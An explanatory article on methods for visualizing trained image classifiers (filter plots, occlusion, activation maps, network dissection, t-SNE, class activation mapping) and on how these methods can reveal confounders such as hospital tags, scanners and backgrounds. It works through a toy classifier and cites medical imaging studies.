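# Why visualizing deep networks helps find confounders, explain behaviour and calibrate confidence in predictions

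## Trained networks and the reasons for looking inside them

Visualizing a neural network means computing pictures from a trained network so that a person can inspect what it has learned. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights. Training tunes the weights on example data until the outputs agree with the answers people supplied. Deep networks chain many layers of this computation. They can be very accurate, but no programmer writes the rule that a network ends up following, and a person can learn little from reading millions of weights.

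*Lecture Notes in Deep Learning* (2020), transcripts of a course at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) in Germany, distinguishes three kinds of visualization: drawings of a network's architecture, such as block diagrams of its layers; plots of its training; and pictures of what the trained network contains. Architecture diagrams help engineers communicate a design, and training plots help them notice that training has stalled. Only the third kind shows what a trained network responds to in an image.

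Most methods for visualizing deep networks were developed for image classification, in which a network assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as dog, cat or truck.

### How an image classifier computes its answer

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an image 32 pixels wide and 32 high, or 3,072 numbers. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across this grid. Each filter in the example is a block of 5 × 5 × 3 weights. At every position the network multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 image values beneath them, then sums the products and a constant called the bias. The sum tends to be large where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the filter. A filter five pixels wide fits into a row of 32 pixels at 28 positions, so one filter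 yields a 28 × 28 grid of sums, called an activation map. Six filters yield six maps, and the next layer slides its own filters over the whole stack.

Between layers, the network applies a nonlinear function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear function, and a linear classifier can learn only one template per class. Each element of the network that outputs a number is a unit, and the number it outputs for a given image is its activation. FAU treats a strong activation as a sign that the unit's feature is probably present in the image, and a weak one as a sign that it is probably absent.

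Filters in the first layer typically match oriented edges and pairs of opposing colours. Units in deeper layers respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters, and Li and colleagues note that these layers are harder to visualize. Deeper units also depend on a larger area of the image. In the Stanford lecture *What’s Going On Inside My Model?*, Katanforoosh gives the example of a third-layer unit whose activation depends on a region of about 80 × 80 pixels in a 256 × 256 image.

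The final layers combine the activations into one number per class, the class score or logit. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(class k) = e^(score of k) / sum of e^(score of j) over all classes j

Suppose a network has only two classes and gives dog a score of 2 and cat a score of 1. Softmax assigns dog a probability of 73%. If the cat score falls to −1 while the dog score stays at 2, the probability of dog rises to 95%, although the evidence for a dog has not changed. This is one reason many visualizations start from the score rather than the probability. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, describes the scores as the evidence for each class and reports that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to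 make the alternatives unlikely.

Several methods also need the gradient, which measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. *An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026) works through the function f = (x + y)·z at x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4, where f equals −12. A small increase in x or y changes f by −4 times that amount, because z multiplies their sum. A small increase in z changes f by 3 times that amount, because x + y is 3. The gradient is the list of these rates, (−4, −4, 3). For a whole network, backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the output and working backwards, multiplying the rate so far by the local rate of each operation.

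Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, which indicates how to adjust them. Visualization can keep the weights fixed and take the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. Both gradients describe only the effect of small changes. For example, if the input to a ReLU is −0.3, the output is zero and a small change leaves it at zero, so the gradient is zero. Increasing the input by 1 would still raise the output to 0.7.

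Image classifiers today come in two main designs. In a convolutional network, every layer works locally because each filter combines only neighbouring values. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, handles them like the words of a sentence and uses self-attention to combine information from patches anywhere in the image. According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated from roughly 2012 to 2020, and transformers took over in 2021. Much of the work on visualization therefore began with convolutional networks. Methods that need only inputs, outputs and gradients apply to both designs, but methods that rely on sliding filters and their maps apply less directly to transformers.

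### Three claims about what the pictures are for

FAU motivates visualization with networks that perform well in the laboratory but fail outside it, and ends by giving three reasons to visualize them. The reasons are to identify confounders, meaning features that predict the label in the collected data but are not part of the task, to explain why a network does or does not work, and to "increase the confidence in predictions". Other authors give similar reasons. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), also in Distill, lists confidence about real-world behaviour, the detection of model bias, and scientific curiosity.

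The lectures support these motivations with examples more than with measurements. Each could be tested by experiment if it were restated as a claim about what a person should be able to do with the picture.

One claim for visualization is that people who inspect the images will notice when a network relies on a confounder. This is easier when they already suspect the confounder, but visualization is much more useful if it also reveals confounders that nobody thought to look for. A fair test must also count false alarms, because images that appeared to reveal a confounder in every network could not distinguish sound networks from faulty ones.

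A visualization is supposed to explain why a network succeeded or failed. It can do so only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes. An unfaithful picture can still look convincing. A viewer with the right explanation should also be able to use it, for example to predict how the output will change when part of the image changes, or to correct the fault.

Increasing people's confidence in predictions is a poor aim if taken literally, because a picture that made them more confident in every prediction, right or wrong, would achieve it. In an example from the same FAU lecture, a network labels a photograph as a panda with 57% confidence. An attacker then uses knowledge of the network to design a faint noise pattern, amounting to one or two grey levels per colour channel, and adds it to the photograph. The photograph looks almost the same to a person, but the network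 now labels it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A visualization should not increase anyone's confidence in that second label. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, observe that explanations can have positive or negative effects on human trust. A negative effect is desirable when the prediction is wrong.

The defensible aim is to match confidence to reliability, both in the probabilities the network outputs and in how far a person relies on it. Model calibration means that the probabilities agree with accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions made at 80% confidence are right. Trust calibration means that people rely on the network where it is reliable and not elsewhere. A picture shown next to a prediction can immediately affect a person's reliance, but it does not change the network's probabilities unless somebody uses what it reveals to change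 the network or its training data.

### Four families of methods

FAU sorts visualization techniques into four groups: simple, activation-based, gradient-based and optimization-based. Each group visualizes something different, so each is useful for different questions. Explanations can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour over all inputs.

| Family | What is drawn | Question it answers | Local or global |
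|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The weights of the first-layer filters, or a map of how far confidence drops as a patch covers each part of an image | Which basic patterns does the network match? Which regions does this prediction depend on? | Filters: global. Covered patches: local |
| Activation-based | Activation maps for one image, the image patches that activate a unit most, or a two-dimensional map that places similar inputs together | Which units respond to this image? Which inputs does a unit respond to, and which does the network treat as alike? | Activation maps: local. The others: global |
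| Gradient-based | The gradient of a class score or a unit's activation with respect to each pixel | Which pixels would change the output most if they changed slightly? | Local |
| Optimization-based | A synthetic image, adjusted step by step to activate a unit or class strongly | What kind of input does this unit or class respond to most? | Mostly global |

A picture of what activates one class describes more than a single prediction but less than the whole model. Wan and colleagues call this semi-local. If the only categories are local and global, it counts as global.

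A doctor deciding about one patient needs a local explanation. A map for that patient's X-ray might show that the score depended on a tag in the corner, but it does not show whether the network depends on tags in general. A global picture may suggest that a class responds strongly to tags, but it cannot establish that a tag decided this patient's result. Investigating a suspected confounder will therefore often require both kinds of explanation.

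Authors divide visualization methods into families differently. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) has three classes. Input modification, which includes covering parts of the image, treats the network as a black box. Deconvolutional methods trace an activation back through the layers to the pixels, and input reconstruction methods construct an input. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a field guide for newcomers, instead puts the synthesis of strongly activating images under backpropagation, together with gradient maps. This grouping is technically sound because both procedures compute a gradient with respect to the input. A gradient map displays the gradient once, whereas synthesis uses it repeatedly to alter the image.

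Courses and papers also classify these methods differently. At the University of Washington, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) divide the subject in *Visualizing and Understanding* into what models have learned and the understanding of input pixels, and they place synthetic images under the second heading. Attribution methods score each part of an input by its contribution to one output, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) splits the recent ones into perturbation-based and gradient-based methods. *Feature Visualization* uses its title phrase for generating examples of what a network responds to, but notes that earlier papers had used the phrase for attribution. These differences arise mostly because some sources sort methods by algorithm and others by the question they address, so a method's family name is weak evidence of what its pictures can establish.

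### A toy classifier with a known fault

Nobody knows a real network's full rule in advance, so it is hard to judge whether a picture of it is right. With a very small network, anyone can read the rule from the formula and check a method's result against it. The network below has the same general form as the teaching network in Nerrise's exercise, with two inputs, a layer of ReLU units and one probability as output.

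Its task is to decide whether an image contains a certain object. The input x1 is the strength of the evidence for the object, and x2 is the visibility of a tag in the corner of the image. Both range from 0 to 1. The tag has nothing to do with the task. The network has two hidden units, which feed a score S:

h1 = max(0, x1 − 0.5)

h2 = max(0, 2·x2 − 0.5)

S = h1 + 2·h2

probability of object = sigmoid(S − 1)

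The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns a score z into a probability for a yes-or-no question, much as softmax does for a list of classes. It returns 50% when z is 0, so the classifier gives "object" a probability above 50% whenever S exceeds 1.

An image with a clear object and a fully visible tag has x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 1. The first unit outputs 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the second outputs 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The score is 0.4 + 2 × 1.5 = 3.4, and sigmoid(2.4) is about 92%. The same arithmetic applies to images with only the object or only the tag.

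| Image | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | S | Probability of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged object | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 92% |
| Untagged object | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Tag alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 88% |

The classifier is right about the tagged object, but it mostly detects the tag, which contributes 3.0 of the 3.4 points in its score. It misses a clearly visible object when the tag is absent and reports an object when only the tag is present. Stronger evidence of the object would not correct the miss, because even at the maximum, x1 = 1 with no tag, the score is only 0.5 and the probability 38%. A tag with no object pushes the probability above 50% as soon as x2 exceeds 0.5.

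## Confounders, and why test accuracy can miss them

The tag in the toy classifier is a confounder in the machine learning sense because it predicts the label without being part of the task. Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for a variable that influences two others and so makes them vary together, even if neither affects the other. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) give this causal definition, and *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) warns that imprecise use of the term makes models harder to interpret.

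The two senses of "confounder" can refer to different things in the same data. Suppose two hospitals mark their X-rays with different metal tags, and one of them also records pneumonia more readily. The hospital is the confounder in the statistical sense because it affects both the tag and the label. The network receives only pixels, so the feature it can use is the tag, which is the confounder in the machine-learning sense. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, recommends reserving the word for the common cause, but acknowledges that most machine-learning research uses it more widely. FAU also uses the wider sense.

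### Neighbouring terms

Researchers often use several related terms as if they were interchangeable, although they describe different things.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Would a held-out test from the same source expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | A link in the data between the label and a feature outside the task | Most tagged X-rays carry the label "pneumonia" | No, the test images share it |
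| Shortcut | A learned rule that relies on such a link | The network answers "pneumonia" when the tag is present | No, the rule still works there |
| Label leakage | A feature that is present only because somebody already knew the answer | A tube that doctors insert after diagnosing a collapsed lung | No |
| Random overfitting | A rule fitted to accidents of the training examples | The network memorizes individual X-rays | Yes |
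| Useful context | Surrounding information that the task allows | Habitat, if the task is to guess which species live in a place | There is no fault to expose |

A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, writes the correlation as P(label | attribute) ≠ P(label) and notes that a model may rely on only some of the attributes that satisfy it. Finding tags in a dataset therefore does not prove that the network uses them. The inequality also holds for genuine signs of disease, so someone still has to decide which attributes are not part of the task. Relying on a shortcut is also called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's face.

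Leakage overlaps with confounding. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of chest tubes, which are used in treatment. A network that learned to detect the tubes would do well on hospital records but miss the untreated patients arriving in an emergency department, whom it is meant to find.

Context is harder to separate from confounding because people use it too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) reports that people react faster to objects in expected surroundings, but their accuracy drops much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing.

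### Three hard cases

Cows usually stand on grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial image-labelling service that gave the label "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in a pasture. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but not cow. If the task is to recognize cows wherever they stand, grass is a confounder, even though its correlation with cows exists in the world and not just in photographs. If the task is only to sort pictures from one pasture, relying on grass might never cause an error.

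Beery and colleagues also used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras to measure how much worse a classifier performs in new surroundings. Its error rate was 19% at the locations where it had trained and 41% at new ones. Cropping each photograph to the animal reduced these rates to 8% and 20%, but the error still more than doubled at new locations, so the wider background cannot explain the whole gap. Lighting, viewing angle and the background left inside the crop may all contribute.

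*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), from Google, adjusted images until a network classified them strongly as dumbbells. The resulting images contained dumbbells with a weightlifter's arm attached. An arm is not part of a dumbbell, so it is a confounder if it helped the network predict the label. The images do not establish whether the network would miss a dumbbell lying on the floor or mistake a bare arm for one, but testing it on photographs of both would.

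The scanner is the most difficult case, because in a working hospital the choice of scanner can correlate with how ill the patient is. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to detect fractures in hip X-rays. The network reached an AUC of 0.78. AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture above a randomly chosen one without, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC fell to 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing, on a test set in which patients with and without fractures were alike in age, sex, symptoms, scanner and other hospital circumstances.

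The scanner is legitimate information for predicting how many patients at that hospital have fractures, but it is a confounder for reading an X-ray. It can mislead a doctor who already knows the patient's circumstances and counts the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a model that combined the network's output with the patient's traits as if the two were independent. It reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

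Confounders often make a network fail on new data, but a network that relies on this kind of confounder may still predict accurately at other hospitals. Portable scanners may be associated with pneumonia almost everywhere, because staff use them for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Zech and colleagues note that a network exploiting such a pattern might generalize well and still have little clinical use.

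### Why a held-out test rewards the confounder

Developers normally split one collection of images at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest, the held-out test set. This can expose a network that has merely memorized its training images, but not one that relies on a confounder, because the confounder is correlated with the label in both parts.

The toy classifier answers "object" for tagged images and "no object" for untagged ones. Suppose that in the original source, 96% of the images with the object carry the tag, and 4% of those without the object do. A rival classifier ignores the tag and correctly classifies 90% of the images in every group. The table compares the two on 1,000 images from the original source and 1,000 from a new source where tags are unrelated to objects.

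| Images | Original source | Tag classifier correct | Object classifier correct | New source | Tag classifier correct | Object classifier correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, tag | 480 | 480 | 432 | 250 | 250 | 225 |
| Object, no tag | 20 | 0 | 18 | 250 | 0 | 225 |
| No object, tag | 20 | 0 | 18 | 250 | 0 | 225 |
| No object, no tag | 480 | 480 | 432 | 250 | 250 | 225 |
| All | 1,000 | 96% | 90% | 1,000 | 50% | 90% |

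A developer who kept whichever classifier scored higher on the held-out images would keep the faulty one. A larger test set from the same source would only estimate the 96% accuracy more precisely. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, make the same point about the images developers set aside to choose between models.

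Training favours the tag for the same reason, because using it reduces the average error that training minimizes. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could have separated the classes by shape, size or position, and it learned position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes.

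### The tank story

Teachers often illustrate this problem with a story about tanks. In FAU's version, the Pentagon wanted a network to detect tanks in photographs. The network was almost perfect in the laboratory but no better than guessing in practice, because the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the forest photographs on sunny ones. FAU adds that this may be an urban legend.

The tank story is probably an urban legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of it in print since 1992 and finds no original report behind any of them. The versions disagree about the decade, the army, the number of photographs and whether the tanks were photographed in sunshine or under cloud. In some, the network fails on held-out photographs from the original collection, which would be overfitting rather than confounding.

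The essay reproduces a 2013 email in which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin claimed to be the source of the tank story. Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network trained to detect tanks. He objected afterwards that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He doesn't mention any test of this idea in the email. The essay suggests that the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose image processing seems to have removed overall brightness. If so, their network could not have used brightness to tell the pictures apart.

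The essay also argues that the legend exaggerates a real problem, because image classifiers usually lose some accuracy on new data but seldom fail completely. In one comparison it cites, a car classifier scored 57% on images from the same collection as its training data and 36% on images from another. The correction is fair, but a partial loss of accuracy is easier to overlook than a complete failure.

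### Documented cases

FAU describes a cleaner example from speech, in which researchers recorded 51 speakers with two microphones at once, one close to the mouth and the other on a video camera about two and a half metres away. They drew a map in which similar recordings lie close together. Ideally, a speaker's two recordings would fall on the same point, but the map split into two groups, one for each microphone. The microphone is therefore a strong cue, although the map doesn't show that a diagnostic system has used it. FAU warns that if patients speak into one microphone and healthy people into another, a classifier will probably learn to distinguish the microphones instead of detecting the illness.

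Zech and colleagues found that trained networks used such a cue. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network.

That drop alone does not identify a cause, since patients and labelling practices also differed. Other results suggest that the network used the hospital as a cue. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. This cue can't help rank patients within a single hospital, where the network's AUC was lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. A second network, trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray, was correct for more than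 99.9% of the X-rays from each.

The researchers then varied the confounder by assembling sets of X-rays that differed only in each hospital's rate of pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out X-rays and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out X-rays and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The gap between the two tests is clear, but the size of the fall in Indiana is uncertain because Indiana contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia.

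Part of the cue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the X-ray. Covering the token would not have removed the whole cue. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

More recent networks have the same weakness. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), researchers could recover the medical centre with 93–99% accuracy from nine of ten large pretrained models for microscope images of tissue. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) reports that diagnostic accuracy generally fell as the correlation between centre and diagnosis grew, although two models lost little accuracy on one dataset.

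Ordinary photographs carry traces of the camera that took them. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues studied 47 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use, in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025). They hid 95% of each photograph to remove most clues about its subject, and trained a simple classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from the encoder's output. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time for every encoder trained on images paired with text, and more than 30% of the time for some of them.

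In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated where this sensitivity comes from. They recompressed ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so that each class tended to have its own JPEG compression setting, and trained networks on versions where this link was weaker or stronger. With stronger links, accuracy rose on test images that shared the link and fell on the original test images, the same pattern as in the table of tagged images. The networks also became better at identifying the camera's make, although only the compression had been manipulated.

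The natural link in ImageNet is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and weak artificial links did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism exists, but not that everyday classifiers depend heavily on the camera.

### The argument for visual inspection

The case for using visualization to find confounders has four premises:

1. A network can be right for the wrong reasons.
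2. Ordinary testing may not show it.
3. A picture can show what the network uses.
4. A viewer will recognize the feature as irrelevant.

The hip-fracture and pneumonia networks support premise 1. Premise 2 follows arithmetically from a shared correlation, and the experiments with pneumonia rates and JPEG settings confirm it.

Premises 3 and 4 are empirical. Zech and colleagues call heatmaps, which colour an image by each region's influence on the output, "inexact", and testing premise 3 requires comparing pictures with what a network is known to compute. Premise 4 is doubtful for cues such as compression traces, which people can barely see. A map could highlight exactly the right pixels without the viewer noticing a problem. Viewers have recognized more obvious cues, including a copyright tag used by a horse classifier and text markers used by COVID-19 X-ray models, but these cases don't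 show how often viewers miss a confounder.

Even the microphone map depended on prior knowledge, because it used a different symbol for each microphone. Without the symbols, a viewer would have seen two clusters and had to guess what separated them.

### Testing without pictures

Another remedy, which needs no visualization, is to test the network on data from elsewhere, ideally from a variety of hospitals, as Zech and colleagues recommend. This directly measures the loss of accuracy that matters to a new user. But it does not identify the feature responsible, and it can miss a confounder that is present in every hospital's data, such as the chest tube.

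The other remedy is to report accuracy separately for each subgroup. In the table of tagged images, sorting the original test set by tag shows that the tag classifier is wrong about all 20 untagged objects, but somebody must first think of sorting by tag. For surgical AI, *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) proposes that experts list features that may accompany an outcome without causing it, such as an instrument that surgeons use mainly in certain procedures, and then check the model against them. Delzer and Bender warn that the necessary group labels rarely exist and that the most informative groups often contain very few images. In the tag example, the check would be impossible if every object in the test set carried a tag.

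A good result on a balanced test also covers only the variables that somebody recorded. Badgeley and colleagues repeated theirs on another team's hip-fracture network, and the network's AUC stayed at 0.99. This is strong evidence that the network did not depend on the balanced variables, but Badgeley's team had fewer variables to balance than for their own network.

At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive held the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand, and until then they had no reason to compare accuracy between the two kinds of image.

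## Simple and activation-based methods: filters, covered patches and unit responses

The argument for visual inspection assumes that a picture can show which features a network uses. The simplest methods display the network's weights, its internal activations, or its output when a patch covers part of the image. Of these, only the patch method directly tests whether a prediction depends on a particular region.

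### Plotting the filters

A first-layer filter multiplies its weights by pixel values, so a program can draw it as a small colour image. The three weights at each position are rescaled, because some may be negative, and become the red, green and blue values of one pixel. In a well-trained network, most of these images show edges and opposing colours. FAU treats very noisy filters as a warning, since the network may have learned the noise of a particular sensor. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, plotted the filters during training and saw that a few dominated the rest, so they capped the magnitude of every filter. They also used visualizations to improve the network's design.

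However, clean filters are weak evidence that a network doesn't rely on confounders. Tags, tumours and dogs all have edges, so a network that relies on a hospital's metal token can have normal first-layer filters.

This kind of plot doesn't work in deeper layers, where a filter multiplies the outputs of earlier filters instead of colours. Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 filters in its first layer, so a second-layer filter has 96 weights at each position, too many to show as one colour. One could draw 96 grey squares instead, but a bright spot in square 17 would mean only that the second-layer filter's sum grows with the output of filter 17 at that position. To interpret the spot, a reader has to know what filter 17 detects, and this gets harder with every layer.

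Even the toy classifier has this problem. Its first-layer weights are 1 for the object and 2 for the tag, which suggests the tag counts twice as much. The output weights, also 1 and 2, widen the difference, but a plot of the first layer doesn't show them.

### Covering part of the image

Occlusion ignores the weights and tests the network from outside. FAU compares it to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from the abilities that disappear after damage to it. Zeiler and Fergus's version works as follows:

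1. Run the network on the intact image and record the probability of the class.
2. Cover one corner with a grey square and run the network again.
3. Record how far the probability has fallen.
4. Move the square a little and repeat until it has visited the whole image.
5. Colour each position on a map according to the fall recorded there.

One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. They also recorded the most probable label for each position of the square, and this label changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the face but not the ball.

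In the toy classifier, covering an input means setting it to zero. The tagged object has a score of 3.4. Covering the object turns off h1 and lowers the score by 0.4, while covering the tag turns off h2 and lowers it by 3.0. An occlusion map would therefore correctly be brightest over the tag. The contrast is greater in probabilities, where covering the object lowers the probability from 92% to 88% and covering the tag lowers it to 35%.

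These two drops add up to the full score only because the toy model's score is the sum of a separate term for each input. In a real network, several regions can supply the same evidence. If an X-ray carried two tags and either alone was enough to produce the full score, covering one at a time would not change it, and the map would be dark over both.

Occlusion also cannot show that a prediction suffered because something was missing. For the untagged object, x2 is already zero, so covering that input has no effect. Covering the object lowers the probability from 35% to 27%, so the map highlights only the object. Someone who saw only this map might conclude that the classifier relies on the right evidence, although it missed the object because there was no tag.

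The size of the square affects the result. A small square might hide one of a dog's eyes but leave enough of the face visible for the probability to stay about the same. A large one blurs the map and can cover an object and a tag together. Finer maps also take more computation. On an image 224 pixels wide and high, a 32-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 25 × 25 = 625 positions, and each requires another run of the network. Moving it one pixel at a time would take 37,249 runs.

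A more basic problem is that the covered images are unlike anything in the training data. A grey square has sharp edges and a shape of its own, so the probability may change because of what the square adds as well as what it hides. Repeating the test with other colours or a blur is a partial check. If the map changes greatly with the filling, it is poor evidence about the hidden content. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fong, 2020) presents methods that search for the regions whose removal affects the prediction most. These methods do not require choosing a square, but they still depend on how the network responds to edited images.

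Zeiler and Fergus also used occlusion to study the network's layers. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of each face and checked whether the activations in a layer rose and fell in the same pattern for every dog. In layer 5, covering an eye or the nose produced less disagreement between the patterns (0.067 to 0.079) than covering random parts (0.107). In layer 7, this difference almost disappeared. The results suggest that layer 5 represents those facial features consistently, although five dogs are a small sample.

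### What units respond to

An activation map shows where in an image a unit responded. In the first layer it resembles a filtered copy of the photograph, with certain edges bright. Deeper maps are coarser because the network shrinks the grid between layers. FAU describes a deep map that seems to respond to faces, but notes that such maps do not explain precisely why the unit responded.

A program can also run a whole dataset through the network, sort the image patches by one unit's activation and display those at the top. These patches suggest what the unit detects, but they can be ambiguous. FAU describes a unit whose top patches could mean it detects either dog faces or dark spots. Another unit's top patches contain red flowers and tomato sauce, but they also share shiny highlights. New images could separate these explanations. For example, a photograph of shiny blue plastic could test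 whether the second unit responds to highlights or to the color red.

Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvnet, which traces an activation back to the pixels, to display the nine strongest responses of each unit in a sample. The image patches that produced one layer-5 unit's responses seemed to have little in common, but the deconvnet showed that the unit was responding to grass in the background. A viewer searching for confounders could easily miss such a cue by comparing only the objects.

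In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured what each unit responds to instead of relying on a viewer's guess. They assembled images with labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they kept the strongest 0.5% of its activations across the dataset, enlarged the active regions to the size of the images and compared them with the labelled regions. They scored the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one.

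A unit counted as a detector of a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. This standard is loose. If the unit's region and the labelled region each covered 100 pixels, an overlap of eight pixels would be enough, because 8 / 192 is about 0.042. Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the resulting labels described what units in a scene classifier responded to. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of labels written by people.

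The method can only assign labels that its dataset contains, so it could not correctly name a unit that responded to a hospital's metal token unless somebody had labelled such tokens.

FAU uses t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) to compare images by their activations across the whole last layer instead of in one unit. t-SNE converts the distances between these lists of activations into probabilities that two images are neighbours. It then moves points, one for each image, around a two-dimensional map until the neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. Images that the network represents similarly tend to end up close together.

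Distances on a t-SNE map are easy to misread. The method penalizes separating neighbours much more than misplacing distant images, so the gap between two clusters does not measure how different they are. It also adapts its scale to the local density of points, so a tight group and a loose group can appear the same size. A different random start can rearrange the clusters.

FAU suggests that sensible neighbourhoods help people develop confidence in the features a network extracts. The toy classifier gives a reason for caution. Its last hidden layer outputs h1 and h2, and h2 is 1.5 for a fully visible tag and 0 for no tag, so a map of these activations would tend to group images by tag. Among the 1,000 images from the original source, the tagged group would contain 480 images with the object and 20 without it, so it would look like a nearly pure cluster of object images.

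### Features that are present and features that are used

Pictures of activations show which features are present in a layer. Later layers may amplify a feature, ignore it or treat it as evidence against the class. For the toy's tagged object, the effect on the score becomes clear only after multiplication by the output weights:

| Unit | Responds to | Activation | Output weight | Contribution to score |
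|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Object | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| h2 | Tag | 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 |

If the output weight of h2 were zero, every picture of the unit's activations would be unchanged, but the tag would have no effect on the score. With a weight of −2, the tag would lower the score.

In a figure by Zeiler and Fergus, the feature with the strongest response is not the one that most affects the class probability. For each position of the grey square, they recorded this probability and the total activation of the layer-5 map that had responded most strongly to the intact image. In a photograph labelled "car wheel", this map responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended mostly on the wheel. In a photograph of a dog with people, the strongest map responded to the people's faces, but the probability depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses several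 maps, so the strongest one need not determine the label.

The FAU lecture presents the same figure as evidence of confounders. According to the lecture, covering the advertisements on the car also lowers the network's confidence, and so does covering the face of the dog's apparent owner. The paper does not draw this conclusion. Its caption describes where the classifier is most sensitive, so covering the text could still cause a smaller fall in probability. The fall in the text map's own activation does not show that the classifier uses the text, because a map that responds to text will weaken whenever a square covers the text. Even a fall in probability for one photograph would be weak evidence that the network had learned to associate advertisements with wheels. A better test would compare many photographs of wheels with and without text.

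Class activation mapping includes the output weights in the picture. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed it for networks that use global average pooling, which reduces each map in the last convolutional layer to a single number before computing the class scores. Let f_k(x, y) be the activation of unit k at position (x, y), and let w_k,c be the weight that connects unit k to class c. Ignoring a bias term and the constant factor from averaging, the class score is

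S_c = sum over k of [ w_k,c × sum over (x, y) of f_k(x, y) ]

Changing the order of the two sums leaves the total the same:

S_c = sum over (x, y) of M_c(x, y), where M_c(x, y) = sum over k of [ w_k,c × f_k(x, y) ]

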